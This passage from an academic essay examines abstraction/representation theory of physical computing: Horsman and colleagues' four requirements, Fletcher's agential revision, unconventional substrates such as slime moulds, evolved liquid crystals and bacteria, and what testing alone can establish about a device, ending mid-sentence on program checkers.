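A user who wants to add two numbers needs a physical state to represent them. Horsman and colleagues call this relation from the abstract domain to the physical one *instantiation* and write it as R̃. They do not treat it as a basic part of the theory, because many descriptions match no physical object, even though every physical object can be described. Horsman's examples are a unicorn and a Turing machine with an infinite tape.

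Instantiation is therefore shorthand for an achievement. Suppose engineers want a physical object whose description is m. They have to find a starting material p₀ and a process H such that

R(H(p₀)) = m

and they need a theory that predicts this result from the description of p₀:

C(R(p₀)) = m.

Together the two equations make a commuting square, though in practice both hold only approximately. R̃(m) is the object that the process produces. For a bridge, p₀ might be a set of steel girders. A good theory lets the engineers try out designs on paper, although they have no routine procedure for choosing which ones to try. Because the bridge is new, they also need grounds for trusting the theory beyond the cases people have tested.

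Those grounds come from many experiments, each with its own square, and every experiment also relies on a theory of its instruments. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos had travelled faster than light, but a faulty cable connection had given events the wrong time stamps. The experimenters had therefore represented the final state of their apparatus incorrectly, and the square failed even though relativity was right. Thompson's averaging instrument caused the opposite problem by making useless circuits look slightly successful.

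Even when a theory is secure, some representations are easier to reverse than others. To enter 2 on a Babbage engine with a marked dial, the user turns the dial to "2". On a punched-card computer, someone has to work out which holes represent the intended data, which people found tedious and often got wrong.

### Experiment, prediction, engineering, computing

An experimenter follows both routes around the square and compares the results. After enough squares have commuted, a physicist can predict what an object will do by taking the upper route alone. Such predictions can also lead to the discovery of new objects. Paul Dirac's theory of the electron contained an abstract object with no known physical counterpart, and experimenters later identified that counterpart as the positron.

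Computing takes the lower route around the square. The user instantiates an abstract problem in the device, lets the device change, and represents its final state as the answer. To add the binary numbers 01 and 10, for example, the user sets high and low voltages in two parts of the hardware, the hardware changes them, and the resulting voltages represent 11. People use computers to avoid carrying out the calculation along the top of the square themselves. Horsman and colleagues accordingly define physical computing as using a physical object to predict the outcome of an abstract process.

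In their 2018 chapter, Horsman and colleagues distinguish three of these activities by their starting point, their goal, and what people change when the difference exceeds ε.

| Activity | Starts from | Aims for | What people correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | A physical object | A description | The description |
| Engineering | A specification | A physical object | The object |
| Computing | An abstract problem | An abstract answer | The device |

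If a planet is not where astronomers calculated, they revise the calculation or the theory behind it, once they have ruled out a faulty instrument. When an adder gives 10 for 01 + 10, people blame the adder rather than arithmetic. Whether people are experimenting or computing therefore depends partly on what they would do about a mismatch. Two laboratories could run the same material with the same inputs, one as an experiment and the other as a computation.

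Some cases fall between the categories. Engineers design earthquake-proof buildings from a theory that they cannot test at full scale, then use data from real earthquakes to improve the theory. Soap films are a different mixed case. People often describe a film stretched between pegs as computing the shortest network that connects them, but real films can settle into a longer network that no small change would shorten. Horsman and colleagues attribute the error to this description. Physics guarantees only that a film reaches a state of balance, so building the film more carefully would not remove the error.

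### The four requirements

Horsman and colleagues list four things that must be in place before anyone can use a physical system as a computer:

1. a theory of the device that people have tested in relevant situations and have confidence in;
2. a representation that works in both directions, so that users can put data in and read results out;
3. at least one basic physical operation that takes input states to output states;
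4. commuting squares for the theory, the representation and the operations, in whatever sequence the computation uses them.

The last requirement covers sequences because engineers build large computations from small ones. Each gate has its own tested square, and a further theory describes what happens when one gate feeds another. A circuit that adds two 64-digit binary numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, far too many to test. But engineers can build it from 64 small adders, each with eight possible inputs. If they have tested the small adders and trust the theory of how to connect them, they have good reason to believe the circuit's output is correct even for inputs nobody has tested.

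Users seldom express their problems in the device's terms, so the theory includes an abstract step before instantiation. The 2014 paper calls this step *embedding*. In an example from the 2018 chapter, seven guests split a restaurant bill of £93.47. They embed the problem as 93.47 ÷ 7 and instantiate it by pressing keys. The display represents 13.352857…, which they convert to £13.36 each, rounding up because they can't pay a fraction of a penny.

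Embedding can also reduce a problem to operations that the machine can perform. Charles Babbage's Difference Engine produced tables of logarithms, although its gears could only add. Its users replaced each logarithm with polynomials, and the polynomials with repeated additions. For the polynomial x − ½x², the values at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.5, 0, −1.5 and −4. The steps between them are −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5, and each step is 1 less than the one before. The engine can therefore find the next value without multiplying, by adding −1 to −2.5 to get the next step, −3.5, and adding that to −4 to get −7.5.

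The ε of the square measures only the errors of the gears. For small x, x − ½x² is close to the natural logarithm of 1 + x, but at x = 0.1 it gives 0.0950, while the true value is about 0.0953. Perfect gears would still produce 0.0950, because this error comes from the embedding.

### The student and the cat

A device that meets the four requirements can be used as a computer, but Horsman and colleagues argue that it is computing only when something is encoding data into it and decoding the results. The 2014 paper calls whatever does the encoding and decoding the *computational entity*, and later papers call it the *representational entity*.

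In abstraction/representation theory, computing depends on a user, which seems to make it subjective. The theory's proponents reply with the example of a student working on a problem with a calculator. The student's existence is not a matter of opinion. An observer can hypothesize that the student is encoding the problem by pressing keys and decoding the display, and can test this, for instance by watching whether different problems lead to different keystrokes and whether the displayed number appears in the written answer. If two observers disagree, there is a fact about which of them is right, even if neither has enough evidence to show it.

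The entity need not be human or conscious, so a programmed AI could use the calculator in the student's place. It also needs no particular intention or attitude towards the device, but it must be capable of the encoding in question. Suppose a cat walks across a keyboard and happens to type a program that solves a differential equation. Although a person might have pressed the same keys, the hypothesis that the cat was encoding the equation is a poor one, because it credits the cat with knowledge of differential equations, which other evidence about cats counts against.

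A person can also take part in a computation without being the representational entity. In some online games, players unknowingly help to optimise circuits or analyse gene sequences. The scientists who set up the game do the encoding and decoding, and the players are part of the computer. The same was true of the clerks who were the original "computers".

In abstraction/representation theory, a device whose output nobody decodes does not compute, even though it goes through the same changes as it would if someone read the output. Horsman and colleagues compare this to Egyptian hieroglyphs between the loss of the language and the decipherment of the Rosetta Stone. The inscriptions could potentially communicate, but did not because nobody could read them. An awkward consequence is that whether a calculator was computing at noon can depend on whether someone looks at the display at one o'clock.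 This makes computing depend on events outside the calculator, but it does not make it a matter of opinion.

Stepney and Kendon (2020) acknowledge in *The representational entity in physical computing* that the original theory's definition of computing did not explicitly include the entity, and they add a linked model of it. Horsman and colleagues (2026) set out the extended theory as a cube, with a second square behind the first. The front face shows the calculator's states and their descriptions, and the back face shows the student, who changes from having a problem to having an answer. The side faces must also commute, because the calculator's initial state must match the student's problem and its final state must give the student the right answer. If an observer has misunderstood the student's problem, the description needs correcting, as in science, but if the calculator's state does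 not match the problem, the device or its settings need correcting, as in engineering.

### Computations chosen after the event

Requiring a representational entity does not by itself rule out the case in which someone measures a stone's temperature at the beginning and end, then chooses a computation to fit, because that person can represent things. Horsman and colleagues object instead that no one can use such a stone to predict anything.

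Suppose a stone is at 14 °C at nine o'clock and 17 °C at noon. Its owner claims that the stone has multiplied, because 14 °C meant "6 × 7" and 17 °C means "42". To choose the second label, the owner had to know already that 6 × 7 is 42. The next day the stone warms from 11 °C to 15 °C, and the owner needs two new labels and another answer worked out in advance. A computer requires a general representation that stays the same from one use to the next, and its users must be able to rely on the computer for answers they do not already have. Descriptions fitted after the fact are still useful during development, as candidates to test on new runs.

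The 2018 chapter applies the argument to Putnam's rock by comparing a broken clock with a slow one. A broken clock can be said to tell the time if someone reinterprets the position of its hands at each moment, but that person needs a second, working clock, which does all the measuring. If a clock is always five minutes slow, its user only has to add five minutes, a small and fixed amount of work, and the clock still measures the time. Putnam's rock is like the broken clock, because whoever assigns automaton states to it has to work out the whole table of assignments without using the rock, and any other rock would have done as well. Horsman and colleagues conclude that the person and the rock cannot perform the supposed computation without a further computer that performs all of it.

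The objection about labels chosen afterwards is separate from the one about the broken clock. The stone's labels change from day to day, so its owner never has a fixed representation to test. But even when the labels are fixed in advance, all the computation can happen in the labelling. The encoder that computes XOR before setting the adder's voltages follows the same rule every day and is right for every input. Only the objection about the broken clock excludes this case.

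### Does the theory allow too many representations?

Dehghani and Caterina (2023), in *Physical Computing*, argue that AR theory does not reliably block the conclusion that everything computes. They find that it places no restrictions on how physical states map to abstract ones, which makes it structurally similar to the simple mapping account, and that it has no causal or counterfactual conditions. In their view, assigning the encoding and decoding to an outside agent does not help, because the mapping remains just as unrestricted. They propose that the mapping should preserve the way physical processes combine.

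The complaint about counterfactuals seems too strong. The first requirement is a theory that people trust for inputs they have not tried, and a theory that covers only a rock's actual history does not meet it. Fletcher (2018), in *Computers in Abstraction/Representation Theory*, reads AR theory as requiring counterfactual relations between physical states and their descriptions, and therefore places it closer to the counterfactual accounts than to simple mapping.

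The complaint about the mapping is harder to answer. The adder whose encoder precomputes XOR, together with a spare wire that stores the second digit, meets all four requirements for computing XOR, even though the encoder has already done the XOR. Engineers understand adders and wires thoroughly. The representation works in both directions because the spare wire keeps the four inputs distinct. The adder takes input states to output states, and the squares for all four inputs commute. The 2018 chapter's remarks about clocks explain what is wrong with this arrangement, but the chapter does not make them a fifth requirement.

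### Fletcher's four problems

Fletcher is more sympathetic to AR theory. He assesses it against six standards that the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini proposed for accounts of physical computation. An account should make computation objective, help explain what computers can do, count the right things as computers, exclude the wrong things, make sense of errors, and classify different kinds of computer.

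He thinks the theory does well on explanation and classification because it draws on the best available science of each device. It also handles errors well, since it distinguishes between a device that gives the wrong value, one that ends in a state the decoding does not cover, and one that leaves the range in which the theory of the device holds, as when a chip overheats. Familiar computers also clearly qualify as computers under the theory. He finds two problems with its objectivity and two with its ability to exclude things that do not compute.

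One problem of objectivity is how to identify the entity doing the encoding. Horsman and colleagues are confident that observation can reveal whether a student is encoding a problem, but Fletcher points out that we recognise the student's encoding because we plausibly attribute intentions to people. There is no agreed test for unfamiliar systems. Horsman and colleagues propose looking for a process that could happen in several physically different ways, all instantiating the same abstract operation, which would suggest that the abstract operation is what matters. Fletcher asks to whom it matters, and which of the many processes with this feature should count.

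Abstraction/representation theory does not determine how to measure the distance between a device's output and the right answer, or what tolerance ε to allow. These choices can reverse the verdict on whether the device computes. If the right answer is 10000000, an output of 01111111 is off by only 1 as a number but differs in all eight digits, while an output of 00000000 is off by 128 but differs in only one digit. Abstraction/representation theory also requires confidence in the theory of the device, and it is not clear what confidence would mean for an entity without a mind.

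To test what the theory excludes, Fletcher considers a rock that is its own representational entity. If the rock has enough possible states, some encoding will match its changes to any given function. Horsman and colleagues reply that nobody has shown a rock to be representing anything, and that representation requires a system to make active and explicit use of the representation. Fletcher answers that the theory contains no account of "active" or "explicit" use that would justify this restriction.

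Fletcher's remaining problem involves a person, who clearly can represent things, choosing a contrived encoding for the rock. The reply in the 2018 chapter is that the person's encoding does all the computing. Fletcher agrees, but again finds nothing in the theory that forbids such an encoding. He objects that the natural remedy, counting the work of preparing the encoding as part of the computation, starts a regress. We would also have to count the work done by whatever computer prepared the encoding, and then the work of designing that computer. Ordinary laptops would no longer count as computers on their own, because engineers used other computers to design them.

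The regress looks avoidable if a rule counts only the work repeated for each input. Engineers designed the laptop without knowing which sums its owner would enter, whereas the encoder that precomputes XOR has to work out a new answer each time the digits change. The rule would therefore exclude that encoder but not the laptop. It would still allow an encoder that looked up its answers in a table prepared beforehand.

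### Agential AR theory

Fletcher proposes to solve all four problems by restricting who can be a representational entity. In his *Agential AR theory*, the entity must be an agent that can understand the relevant abstract objects, including the encoding and decoding; observe the device's final state and compare it with a prediction; and, at least in principle, gather evidence about whether the theory of the device is right. People qualify as agents in this sense, unlike rocks. He leaves it to cognitive science, including research on animals and artificial intelligence, to determine where the boundary lies, and expects agreement to develop over time.

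Agents also settle the question of accuracy, because their purposes determine the measure of distance and the size of ε. A theory is valid for a function f if

D(R(H(R̃(E(c))))) ≈ f(c), to within ε,

for every input c. Here E is the abstract embedding and D the corresponding step back from the device's description to the answer. This is the equation D(H(E(x))) = f(x) with each crossing between the abstract and the physical written out separately. It may look circular, because instantiation was supposed to require a valid theory already. He replies that an agent can try to instantiate something without knowing that the attempt will succeed.

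He says it follows that an unsuccessful computation is not a computation. This fits poorly with his praise for how the original theory handles errors. Because of a design fault, early Pentium chips divided a few pairs of numbers incorrectly and most correctly. On a strict reading of the formula, they were not computing division even when they got it right. One could restrict f to the inputs they divide correctly, but then the chips would make no errors by definition.

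Fletcher excludes contrived encodings by allowing only those that the agent can directly grasp. Most laptop users could not describe how the machine's voltages represent their data, but its designers could, and he counts both as members of one community of knowers. No one can directly grasp a mapping from the microscopic states of a rock to the states of a chess program, so his condition excludes it.

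But a rule can be easy to understand and still do much of the computation. The revised theory still permits the rule "work out the XOR, then set the voltage" because it is easy to grasp. Conversely, the readout for Fernando and Sojakka's bucket of water assigned weights to about 700 readings. An ordinary computer found and applied those weights, and it is doubtful that anyone could directly grasp the pattern they picked out. Limits on the encoder's computing power, like those Aaronson and others discuss, address hidden computation more directly.

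Fletcher accepts that his revision probably rules out a bacterium being its own representational entity, which Horsman and colleagues allow. In 2026 they moved further from his position, writing that the entity need not be a brain or even organic, and allowing a machine under automatic control to stand in for the engineer who designed it.

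## Whether computing requires a theory of the device

Nobody can explain why the evolved liquid crystal can distinguish two tones, so it seems to fail the first of AR theory's four requirements, a tested and trusted theory of the device. In their 2014 paper, Horsman and colleagues think people can still compute with it, but only under conditions close to those of the original tests. Their reasons apply to any device that works without an explanation.

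### The argument from confidence

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. To compute is to use a physical system to predict the result of an abstract process.
2. A prediction concerns a case that nobody has already checked.
3. People can therefore compute with a device only if they have good grounds for confidence that its square commutes in unchecked cases.
4. A phenomenological model gives them those grounds only for cases like the ones they tested, on a device of the same size.
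5. The liquid crystal device has only a phenomenological model.
6. So people can compute with it inside the tested range but not outside.

The first two premises fit ordinary practice, since nobody needs to consult the display about a tone they have already identified. Repeating a tested input also counts as a new case because, as Horsman and colleagues point out, every later use of a theory goes beyond its tests, if only because it happens at a different time.

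The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. A phenomenological model can support predictions. If a hundred bursts at 100 Hz have all given a low reading, the next one probably will too. But we can't tell from the model which conditions matter. Engineers know that a transistor's behaviour depends on its temperature and not on the colour of its case. The liquid crystal experimenters knew which conditions they had held constant, but not which of them mattered. Horsman and colleagues accordingly say that much more is needed to convince people that a phenomenological theory accounts for every relevant change.

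They do let users fill gaps between tested cases by assuming that behaviour varies smoothly. Thompson's chip gave a steady output for high tones, so a user could reasonably trust it at an untested frequency between two tested ones in that region. But the user could not have learned about the effect of temperature from a list of frequencies and voltages. The range is narrower still for the liquid crystal, which was tested on only two tones and whose configurations failed when reloaded. To be inside the tested range, a configuration must therefore not have been reloaded since the test, a condition nobody would have thought to list beforehand.

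### Moulds, films and black boxes

Horsman and colleagues support the argument with three other devices. They examine the slime mould most closely in their 2018 chapter. It describes experiments in which a mould filled a maze about 4 cm across. The experimenters put food at the entrance and exit, and over eight hours the mould withdrew from the dead ends and longer routes.

In two of the 19 trials the mould formed no path, and in three it stayed in all the branches. When it settled on one of two routes that differed in length by 20%, it always took the shorter. When the routes differed by 2%, it took the shorter five times and the longer six. Horsman and colleagues conclude that the mould finds approximately the shortest path, most of the time, in mazes of this size, but they report no evidence that the method works in large mazes. Someone could compute with the mould by accepting a large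 ε and running each problem several times.

A person who trusts a soap film to find the shortest network may be very confident and still get the wrong answer, because their theory of the film is wrong rather than missing. Confidence alone is therefore not enough, so the argument has to specify "good" grounds.

The remaining case is the early machines of D-Wave, a company that builds quantum hardware. D-Wave first presented them as quantum annealers, which use quantum effects to settle into a low-energy state that represents a solution. By 2014, according to Horsman and colleagues, the consensus, including at D-Wave, was that this simple account predicted the machines' abilities poorly. Researchers had begun to treat the machines as black boxes, describing mathematically how their outputs depended on their inputs. They had an excellent theory of the underlying physics, quantum mechanics, but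 no good theory of these particular devices.

### Larger devices and longer computations

Testing a small device may give little information about a large one. Digital engineers avoid this problem by building large devices from small, tested circuits. Slime moulds and liquid crystal displays are instead scaled up by making the whole device bigger, so each new size needs its own tests. Horsman and colleagues think the same was arguably true of the D-Wave machines.

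In *When does an unconventional substrate compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and Kendon explain why even a respectable theory of a material may fail when people compute with it. An engineered material may need a quite different theory from the same material in its natural state. The theory of a liquid crystal in an ordinary display, for example, need not cover one with five evolved voltages across it. A theory may also be accurate enough for its original purpose but not for a long computation, in which each step passes its errors to the next.

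If the mould chooses at random between nearly equal routes, it will take the shorter route at ten successive forks only once in 1,024 attempts, assuming that its choice at one fork doesn't affect its choice at another. A theory of composition would let us determine whether that assumption is true, which we can't do from trials in one small maze.

Devices made of several kinds of parts add another difficulty, because people may understand some parts better than others. Horsman, Stepney and Kendon warn that combining the separate theories can reduce confidence in the whole. A device in which a liquid crystal passes its output to a slime mould would need a theory of the connection as well as of both materials.

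### Whether the two verdicts agree

Horsman and colleagues state a stricter rule elsewhere in the 2014 paper. If people lack confidence that the square commutes, the device "is not computing". People who respond to a mismatch by redesigning the device are engineering it, while those who revise their theory are experimenting on it.

The rule agrees with the verdict on the liquid crystal if confidence can vary from one range of inputs to another. Users who have seen the device sort many bursts at 100 Hz and 5 kHz have some confidence about those tones, so the device computes on those inputs. They have little or no confidence about a display twice the size, so that display does not compute.

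But the two statements describe the failure outside the range differently. The milder one, that "we cannot meaningfully compute" with the liquid crystal there, describes a limit on its users. The harsher one describes what happens in the laboratory. Suppose someone plays an untested tone of 7 kHz, gets a reading above 0.1 volts and writes down "high". The answer is right, and the encoding, the physical change and the decoding all took place. The milder statement implies that the user had no good reason to rely on the answer, while the harsher one implies that no computation occurred. The harsher conclusion follows from the first premise only if an unjustified prediction doesn't count as a prediction, but in ordinary usage it does.

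Relying on a device's results without checking them is a better sign of computing than how people respond to its errors, since people who are computing also correct the device. For example, an accountant may rely on a laptop's sums without checking them, then have it repaired when it adds incorrectly. The repair doesn't show that the accountant had been engineering the laptop rather than computing with it.

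### Whose confidence counts

Suppose two technicians use the liquid crystal, and only one has read the record of its tests. They play the same tones, read the same meter and write down the same answers. Taken literally, the harsher rule implies that the device computes only for the technician who has read the record, and that it will start computing for the other when she reads it.

Abstraction/Representation (AR) theory already makes computing depend on whether someone decodes the output. But reading a display is a step in the process that an observer could film, whereas opening the record changes none of the steps.

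Users can also lose confidence in a device. When the fault in the Pentium chip became public, owners had reason to doubt every division, including the great majority that the chip performed correctly. It would be strange if those correct divisions stopped being computations that day and became computations again as each owner learned which numbers the fault affected.

One reply is that confidence belongs to a community rather than to each user, much as Fletcher lets laptop owners rely on the designers' knowledge. This covers the technician who hasn't read the record, because her colleague has, but not someone who got the same answers from the device before anyone had tested it.

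Fletcher's revised theory avoids the problem because it requires the decoded outputs to match the function but does not require the user to have already gathered evidence that they do. The early user of the liquid crystal may therefore have been computing without knowing it.

He still thinks people need a theory of a device before they can deliberately compute with it. People who found an alien computer, he says, would first have to develop a theory of how it behaves in enough circumstances. A phenomenological model might be enough, since he doesn't require them to understand its components.

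### Gears before mechanics

People computed with machines long before they had modern physics. Blaise Pascal's adding machine dates from 1642, 45 years before Isaac Newton published his laws of motion. According to Horsman and colleagues, writing in 2026, nobody disputes that Pascal's machine computes. In 2018 they mentioned two much older candidates for the first computer built by people, Stonehenge and the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that used gears to predict the positions of the Sun and Moon.

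The makers of these devices could not have explained why bronze is rigid, but they knew that when one gear turns by three teeth, the gear it meshes with does too. The theory of Babbage's Difference Engine in the 2018 chapter is largely of this kind. It describes how cogs combine rotations, and it grew out of clockmaking. A theory can therefore meet AR theory's requirement without explaining the materials. Since every theory leaves something unexplained, physical and phenomenological models differ in degree.

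At the other extreme, Fletcher observes that a theory giving every physical state the same description is valid for any set of objects. Such a theory never makes a wrong prediction, but nobody could use it to tell one answer from another.

The theory of gears is more useful than the liquid crystal's test results because it describes parts and how they combine, so it applies to thirty wheels as well as to three. But the theory did not guarantee a working machine. Small differences between the Difference Engine and the model of it made the engine faulty, because errors cascaded through the gears. Modern precision engineering later made these differences negligible.

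### Bacteria

Horsman, Kendon and colleagues (2017), in *Abstraction and Representation in Living Organisms*, hold that bacteria compute, although a bacterium knows nothing about its proteins, unlike Pascal, who knew how his gears worked. One of their examples is *E. coli*, which swims by rotating a long thread called a flagellum. Receptors in its surface detect nutrients. When the nutrient level falls, a protein called CheA attaches a phosphate group to another protein, CheY, which moves through the cell and binds to the flagellum's motor. If enough CheY binds, the motor reverses, and the cell tumbles and sets off in a random direction. A slower reaction adjusts the receptors to recent conditions, so the cell can respond to a change in the nutrient level.

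They cite the arbitrary link between CheY and the cell's behaviour as evidence that the protein carries a signal. In another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, CheY with a phosphate group makes the cell swim smoothly instead of tumbling. They infer that the process depends on the message, not on the particular molecule.

They call the control of the flagellum a clear example of computation, but they analyse only signalling in detail, which AR theory treats as a simple computation whose output equals its input. They leave open how much processing an organism must do to count as computing in a fuller sense. Even signalling requires a good theory of the signalling device, so the bacterium still needs to get one from somewhere.

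Horsman and colleagues say that good theories may come from science, when people build the device, or from evolution, when the device is part of an organism. They also say that the organism has no abstract model of itself, so evolution cannot provide a description that a bacterium consults. It seems to provide only the mechanism itself, together with its history. Natural selection tested the mechanism, because ancestors whose signals tracked their food left more descendants.

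If a history of selection counts as a theory for *E. coli*, it should also count for Thompson's evolved chip. The bacterium uses its own signals, while people use the chip, but in both cases selection gives a reason to expect reliable behaviour. That reason covers only the conditions that arose during selection, and the chip began to falter outside the temperatures at which it had evolved. Selection therefore justifies the same limited confidence as a phenomenological model, whether or not anyone has that confidence.

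Horsman and colleagues use the biologists' theory differently, to find out whether the bacterium is signalling, and the signalling does not depend on the theory. Their diagram labels the message carried by CheY as "Food!", although their description implies that more CheY with phosphate attached means food is becoming scarcer. The cell tumbles at the same moments under either label. In a similar case from their 2014 paper, scientists accepted only in the 1960s, after much debate, that a honeybee's "waggle dance" transmits information, but whether it did was always a question of fact.

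Modeling a physical process as a computation does not make it one. Physicists can model how energy travels through a leaf during photosynthesis as a process that quantum computers might use to find a shortest path. Horsman and colleagues deny that the leaf is computing the path, because they find no sign that anything in the leaf uses a representation of it.

### The centrifugal governor

In 2026 Horsman and colleagues extended the account to a purely mechanical device, the centrifugal governor of a steam engine. Two heavy balls hang from arms that spin with the engine. If the engine speeds up, the balls rise and lift a collar, and a lever from the collar partly closes the steam valve. Millers used governors to control their millstones in the seventeenth century, and James Watt later adapted them to steam engines. James Clerk Maxwell did not publish his mathematical paper on governors until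 1868.

Horsman and colleagues say that the governor computes the difference between the engine's actual and desired speeds, and that the engine uses the answer in place of the engineer who designed it. They add that the governor is not itself a computer, because the governor and engine together produce a physical result, a steady speed, rather than an abstract answer.

They list three conditions for computing, which are a representation that takes physical states to abstract ones, a square that commutes, and an entity that owns the representation and wants the result. They do not include confidence or a tested theory. They also present the governor as a newly recognised case of computing in an old machine, which implies that governors were computing for centuries before anyone described them that way.

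The governor is weaker evidence against the theory requirement than it first appears. Millers didn't think of governors as subtracting one speed from another, but they could see that faster rotation lifted the balls, and they trusted the result. The 2026 paper also defines instantiation in terms of repeated scientific testing, so its definition may still require a theory. The paper distinguishes a theory of how the user forms its problem from a theory of how the device carries out the computation. The steam engine has neither theory, but scientists supply the first when they analyse the system, and the engineer may have had only a rough version of the second.

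Some philosophers would reject the example. In 1995 Tim van Gelder used the governor as an example of a system that regulates something without computing. He argued that the angle of the arms is correlated with the engine's speed but does not represent it. Horsman and colleagues reply that treating the collar's height as a representation of speed helps explain why engineers designed the linkages as they did. If van Gelder is right, the governor has no bearing on whether computing requires a theory. Either way, the bacterium is the harder test, because no engineer designed it.

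### Three readings of the requirement

Some of the confusion comes from using "theory" to mean both a record of tests and an explanation of why a device works. If it means an explanation, the theory requirement can be read in three ways, and whether the liquid crystal meets it depends on the reading.

| An explanation is necessary for | Tones like those tested | Untested tone, right answer |
|---|---|---|
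| Computing to occur | Does not compute | Does not compute |
| Anyone to know that computing occurs | May compute, but nobody knows | May compute, but nobody knows |
| Extending the device to new kinds of case | Computes, and its testers can know this | May compute, but nobody should rely on it |

Horsman and colleagues' own conclusions rule out the strictest reading. They accept that a descriptive model of the liquid crystal is enough for people to compute with it within the tested range, and their 2018 treatment of the slime mould is equally permissive.

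The reading about knowledge has more support. In 2014 they described computing as a matter of fact that observers may lack the evidence to settle. They introduced the four requirements as conditions for using a system as a computer, then said that all four must be present for anyone to identify it as acting as one. They needed a detailed account of the proteins to find any signalling in bacteria, because nobody can ask a bacterium what it is encoding. Harding and Miller, by contrast, chose the liquid crystal's encoding and decoding themselves, so they could check its answers without explaining its physics.

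The reading about new cases fits best with what Horsman and colleagues say about the liquid crystal, the mould and the problems of scale. It does not quite fit their stricter rule, which requires justified confidence, even if only from tests, for computing to occur. Their later work is hard to reconcile with that rule, since a bacterium has no confidence and the three conditions of 2026 do not mention it. It seems better to treat confidence as a condition for relying on a device.

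On that view, whether Thompson's chip computes does not depend on anyone knowing how it retains the length of a pulse. That knowledge would help engineers predict whether the same configuration would work on another chip or at 60 °C, and whether one such circuit could safely send its output to another.

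## What testing alone can establish

Someone who doesn't know how Thompson's chip retains the length of a pulse can still heat the chip to 60 °C and see whether it works. How far such tests can replace a physical model depends on the task, especially on how many inputs there are and how hard it is to check an answer.

### All four cases

A two-input gate has only four possible pairs of input digits, so a tester can try them all. If every answer is right, designers of such a small device seem to have little left to predict with the theory that Horsman and colleagues expect them to develop through testing.

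But the tester measured the four cases at one temperature, on a device of one age, and in one order. The order matters if the gate has any memory. A gate that might respond to the previous case as well as the present one needs 16 tests, one for each ordered pair of cases. Another gate might compute AND until it receives a particular series of ten cases, and OR after that. It needs only about a dozen internal states, but a tester who doesn't know the series may have to supply about a million cases (4¹⁰) to trigger the change. A finite series of tests is enough if the tester can reset the gate and knows a limit on the number of internal states, but that limit has to come from some knowledge of what is inside the gate.

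Ageing is even harder to test, because nobody can test a new gate in the condition it will be in after ten years. Manufacturers run chips hot for weeks, then use a physical model of how heat speeds up wear to convert the results into years of ordinary use.

### Three hundred trials

Testers can only sample the 2¹²⁸ possible inputs of a 64-digit binary adder. Suppose the circuit gives wrong answers to a fraction p of the inputs, drawn at random from some distribution. The chance that n independent trials reveal no error is

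(1 − p)ⁿ

A device that errs on at least 1% of inputs has at most a 0.99^300 chance, or about 0.049, of passing 300 independent random trials. Passing all 300 therefore puts the error rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. For n trials without failure, the limit is about 3/n.

The limit does not depend on the number of possible inputs, so sampling is practical even for large domains. But a limit of 1% still allows errors on more than 10³⁶ of the adder's inputs. To put the error rate below one in a billion, a tester needs about three billion trials. The Pentium's division errors were so rare that an ordinary user would probably never encounter one, although someone who did enormous numbers of divisions almost certainly would. The errors came from five missing entries in a table inside the chip. Random tests have a better chance of finding such a fault than tests that people devise, because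 engineers who believe that the chip never uses part of a table have no reason to write a test for that part.

One of the bound's two conditions is that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. A device that fails on 1% of the test inputs could fail on every input that a particular user cares about. Testing Thompson's chip on three hundred waves with equal high and low parts would give no evidence of how it responds when the parts are unequal.

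The other proviso is that the device has not changed since the tests. More trials on the same afternoon don't help, because 300 trials at 23 °C sample the inputs 300 times at a single temperature. The tester could also vary the temperature, humidity and supply voltage at random, but someone has to choose which conditions to vary, and could easily leave out one like the reloading that upset the liquid crystal. "Not changed" here means that nothing relevant to the device's behaviour has changed, and which changes are relevant depends on its physics. The 300 trials are not evidence that nothing relevant has changed, though people can have good evidence of that without a theory of the device, for instance because similar devices have worked for years.

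Sampling can also mislead when testers choose devices, rather than inputs, at random. Manufactured copies of a design differ slightly, and *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026) examines the effect of these differences in a simulated device that computes with waves. Testing random copies underestimated the worst error, and a directed search found larger ones. The copies with the largest errors were often not the most physically degraded, so a tester could not reliably find them by checking physical condition. The search used gradients computed through the simulation, which are not available to a tester with only a black box.

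### Materials configured on examples

When an evolutionary search configures a material, it has already used some of the inputs to choose the configuration. Broersma and colleagues point out that the search has more or less forced the material to give the right outputs for a chosen set of problem instances, and that the material is not executing a program for the problem. Nothing guarantees the right outputs for instances outside that set.

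A successful search doesn't guarantee correct results even on the chosen instances, because it judges each configuration by an overall score, which can be high even if the material always gets one instance wrong. Broersma and colleagues therefore say that someone has to check the instances one by one when the search ends.

A perfect record on the instances used to select a configuration is also weaker evidence than the same record on new instances. Suppose a search tries configurations that are each wrong on 5% of instances, with independent errors. Each configuration has about a 0.6% chance of passing 100 random instances. If the search tries 1,000 configurations, the chance that at least one passes is about 99.7%, even though they all have the same error rate.

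Testing on fresh instances restores the sampling bound, with both of its provisos, but it still can't establish with certainty that the system will solve any particular instance correctly. Many problems also have instances of unlimited size, and a tester can sample only up to some size. Broersma and colleagues think it likely that a limited amount of material, with a limited number of inputs and outputs, can handle only a limited range of them. They suggest that the method is better suited to tasks such as recognising speech or faces, which are hard to write programs for.

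### Answers that users can check

For some tasks, a user can check each answer directly. Suppose someone enters 8,051 into an unexplained material and reads out 83 and 97. Multiplying the two numbers confirms the answer, regardless of the temperature, the material's age or its earlier results on other numbers. The multiplication doesn't show whether the material did the factoring, which has to be tested with an experiment that leaves the material out.

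Such checks can confirm a solution but often can't show that no solution, or no better one, exists. If the material returns no factors, 8,051 might be prime or the material might have failed. A user can confirm that a slime mould's route connects the two pieces of food and measure its length, but can't tell from the route alone that no shorter one exists.

Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, extended this idea to problems whose answers are not so easy to confirm. A *program checker* takes an input and a program meant to solve the problem, and may also run the program on other inputs. As Kompella and Adleman (1991) define it in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, the checker must report "correct" if the program is right on every input and "buggy" if the program is wrong on the given input. In each case the chance of a false report must be at most 1/2ᵏ, where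 the user chooses k. If the program is right on the given input but wrong elsewhere, either report is acceptable.

Every computable problem has a useless checker, which runs a program already known to be correct and compares the answers. A good checker must therefore run much faster than any program that solves the problem, not counting the time it spends waiting for the program under test. Kompella and Adleman note that a checker tests the whole computation, including the hardware, and that the same checker works for every program meant to solve the problem. It could also be applied to another physical system, such as a tank of water.

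Their own example is modular exponentiation, which means finding the remainder when aᵇ is divided by m. RSA encryption relies on it. The checker uses the identity

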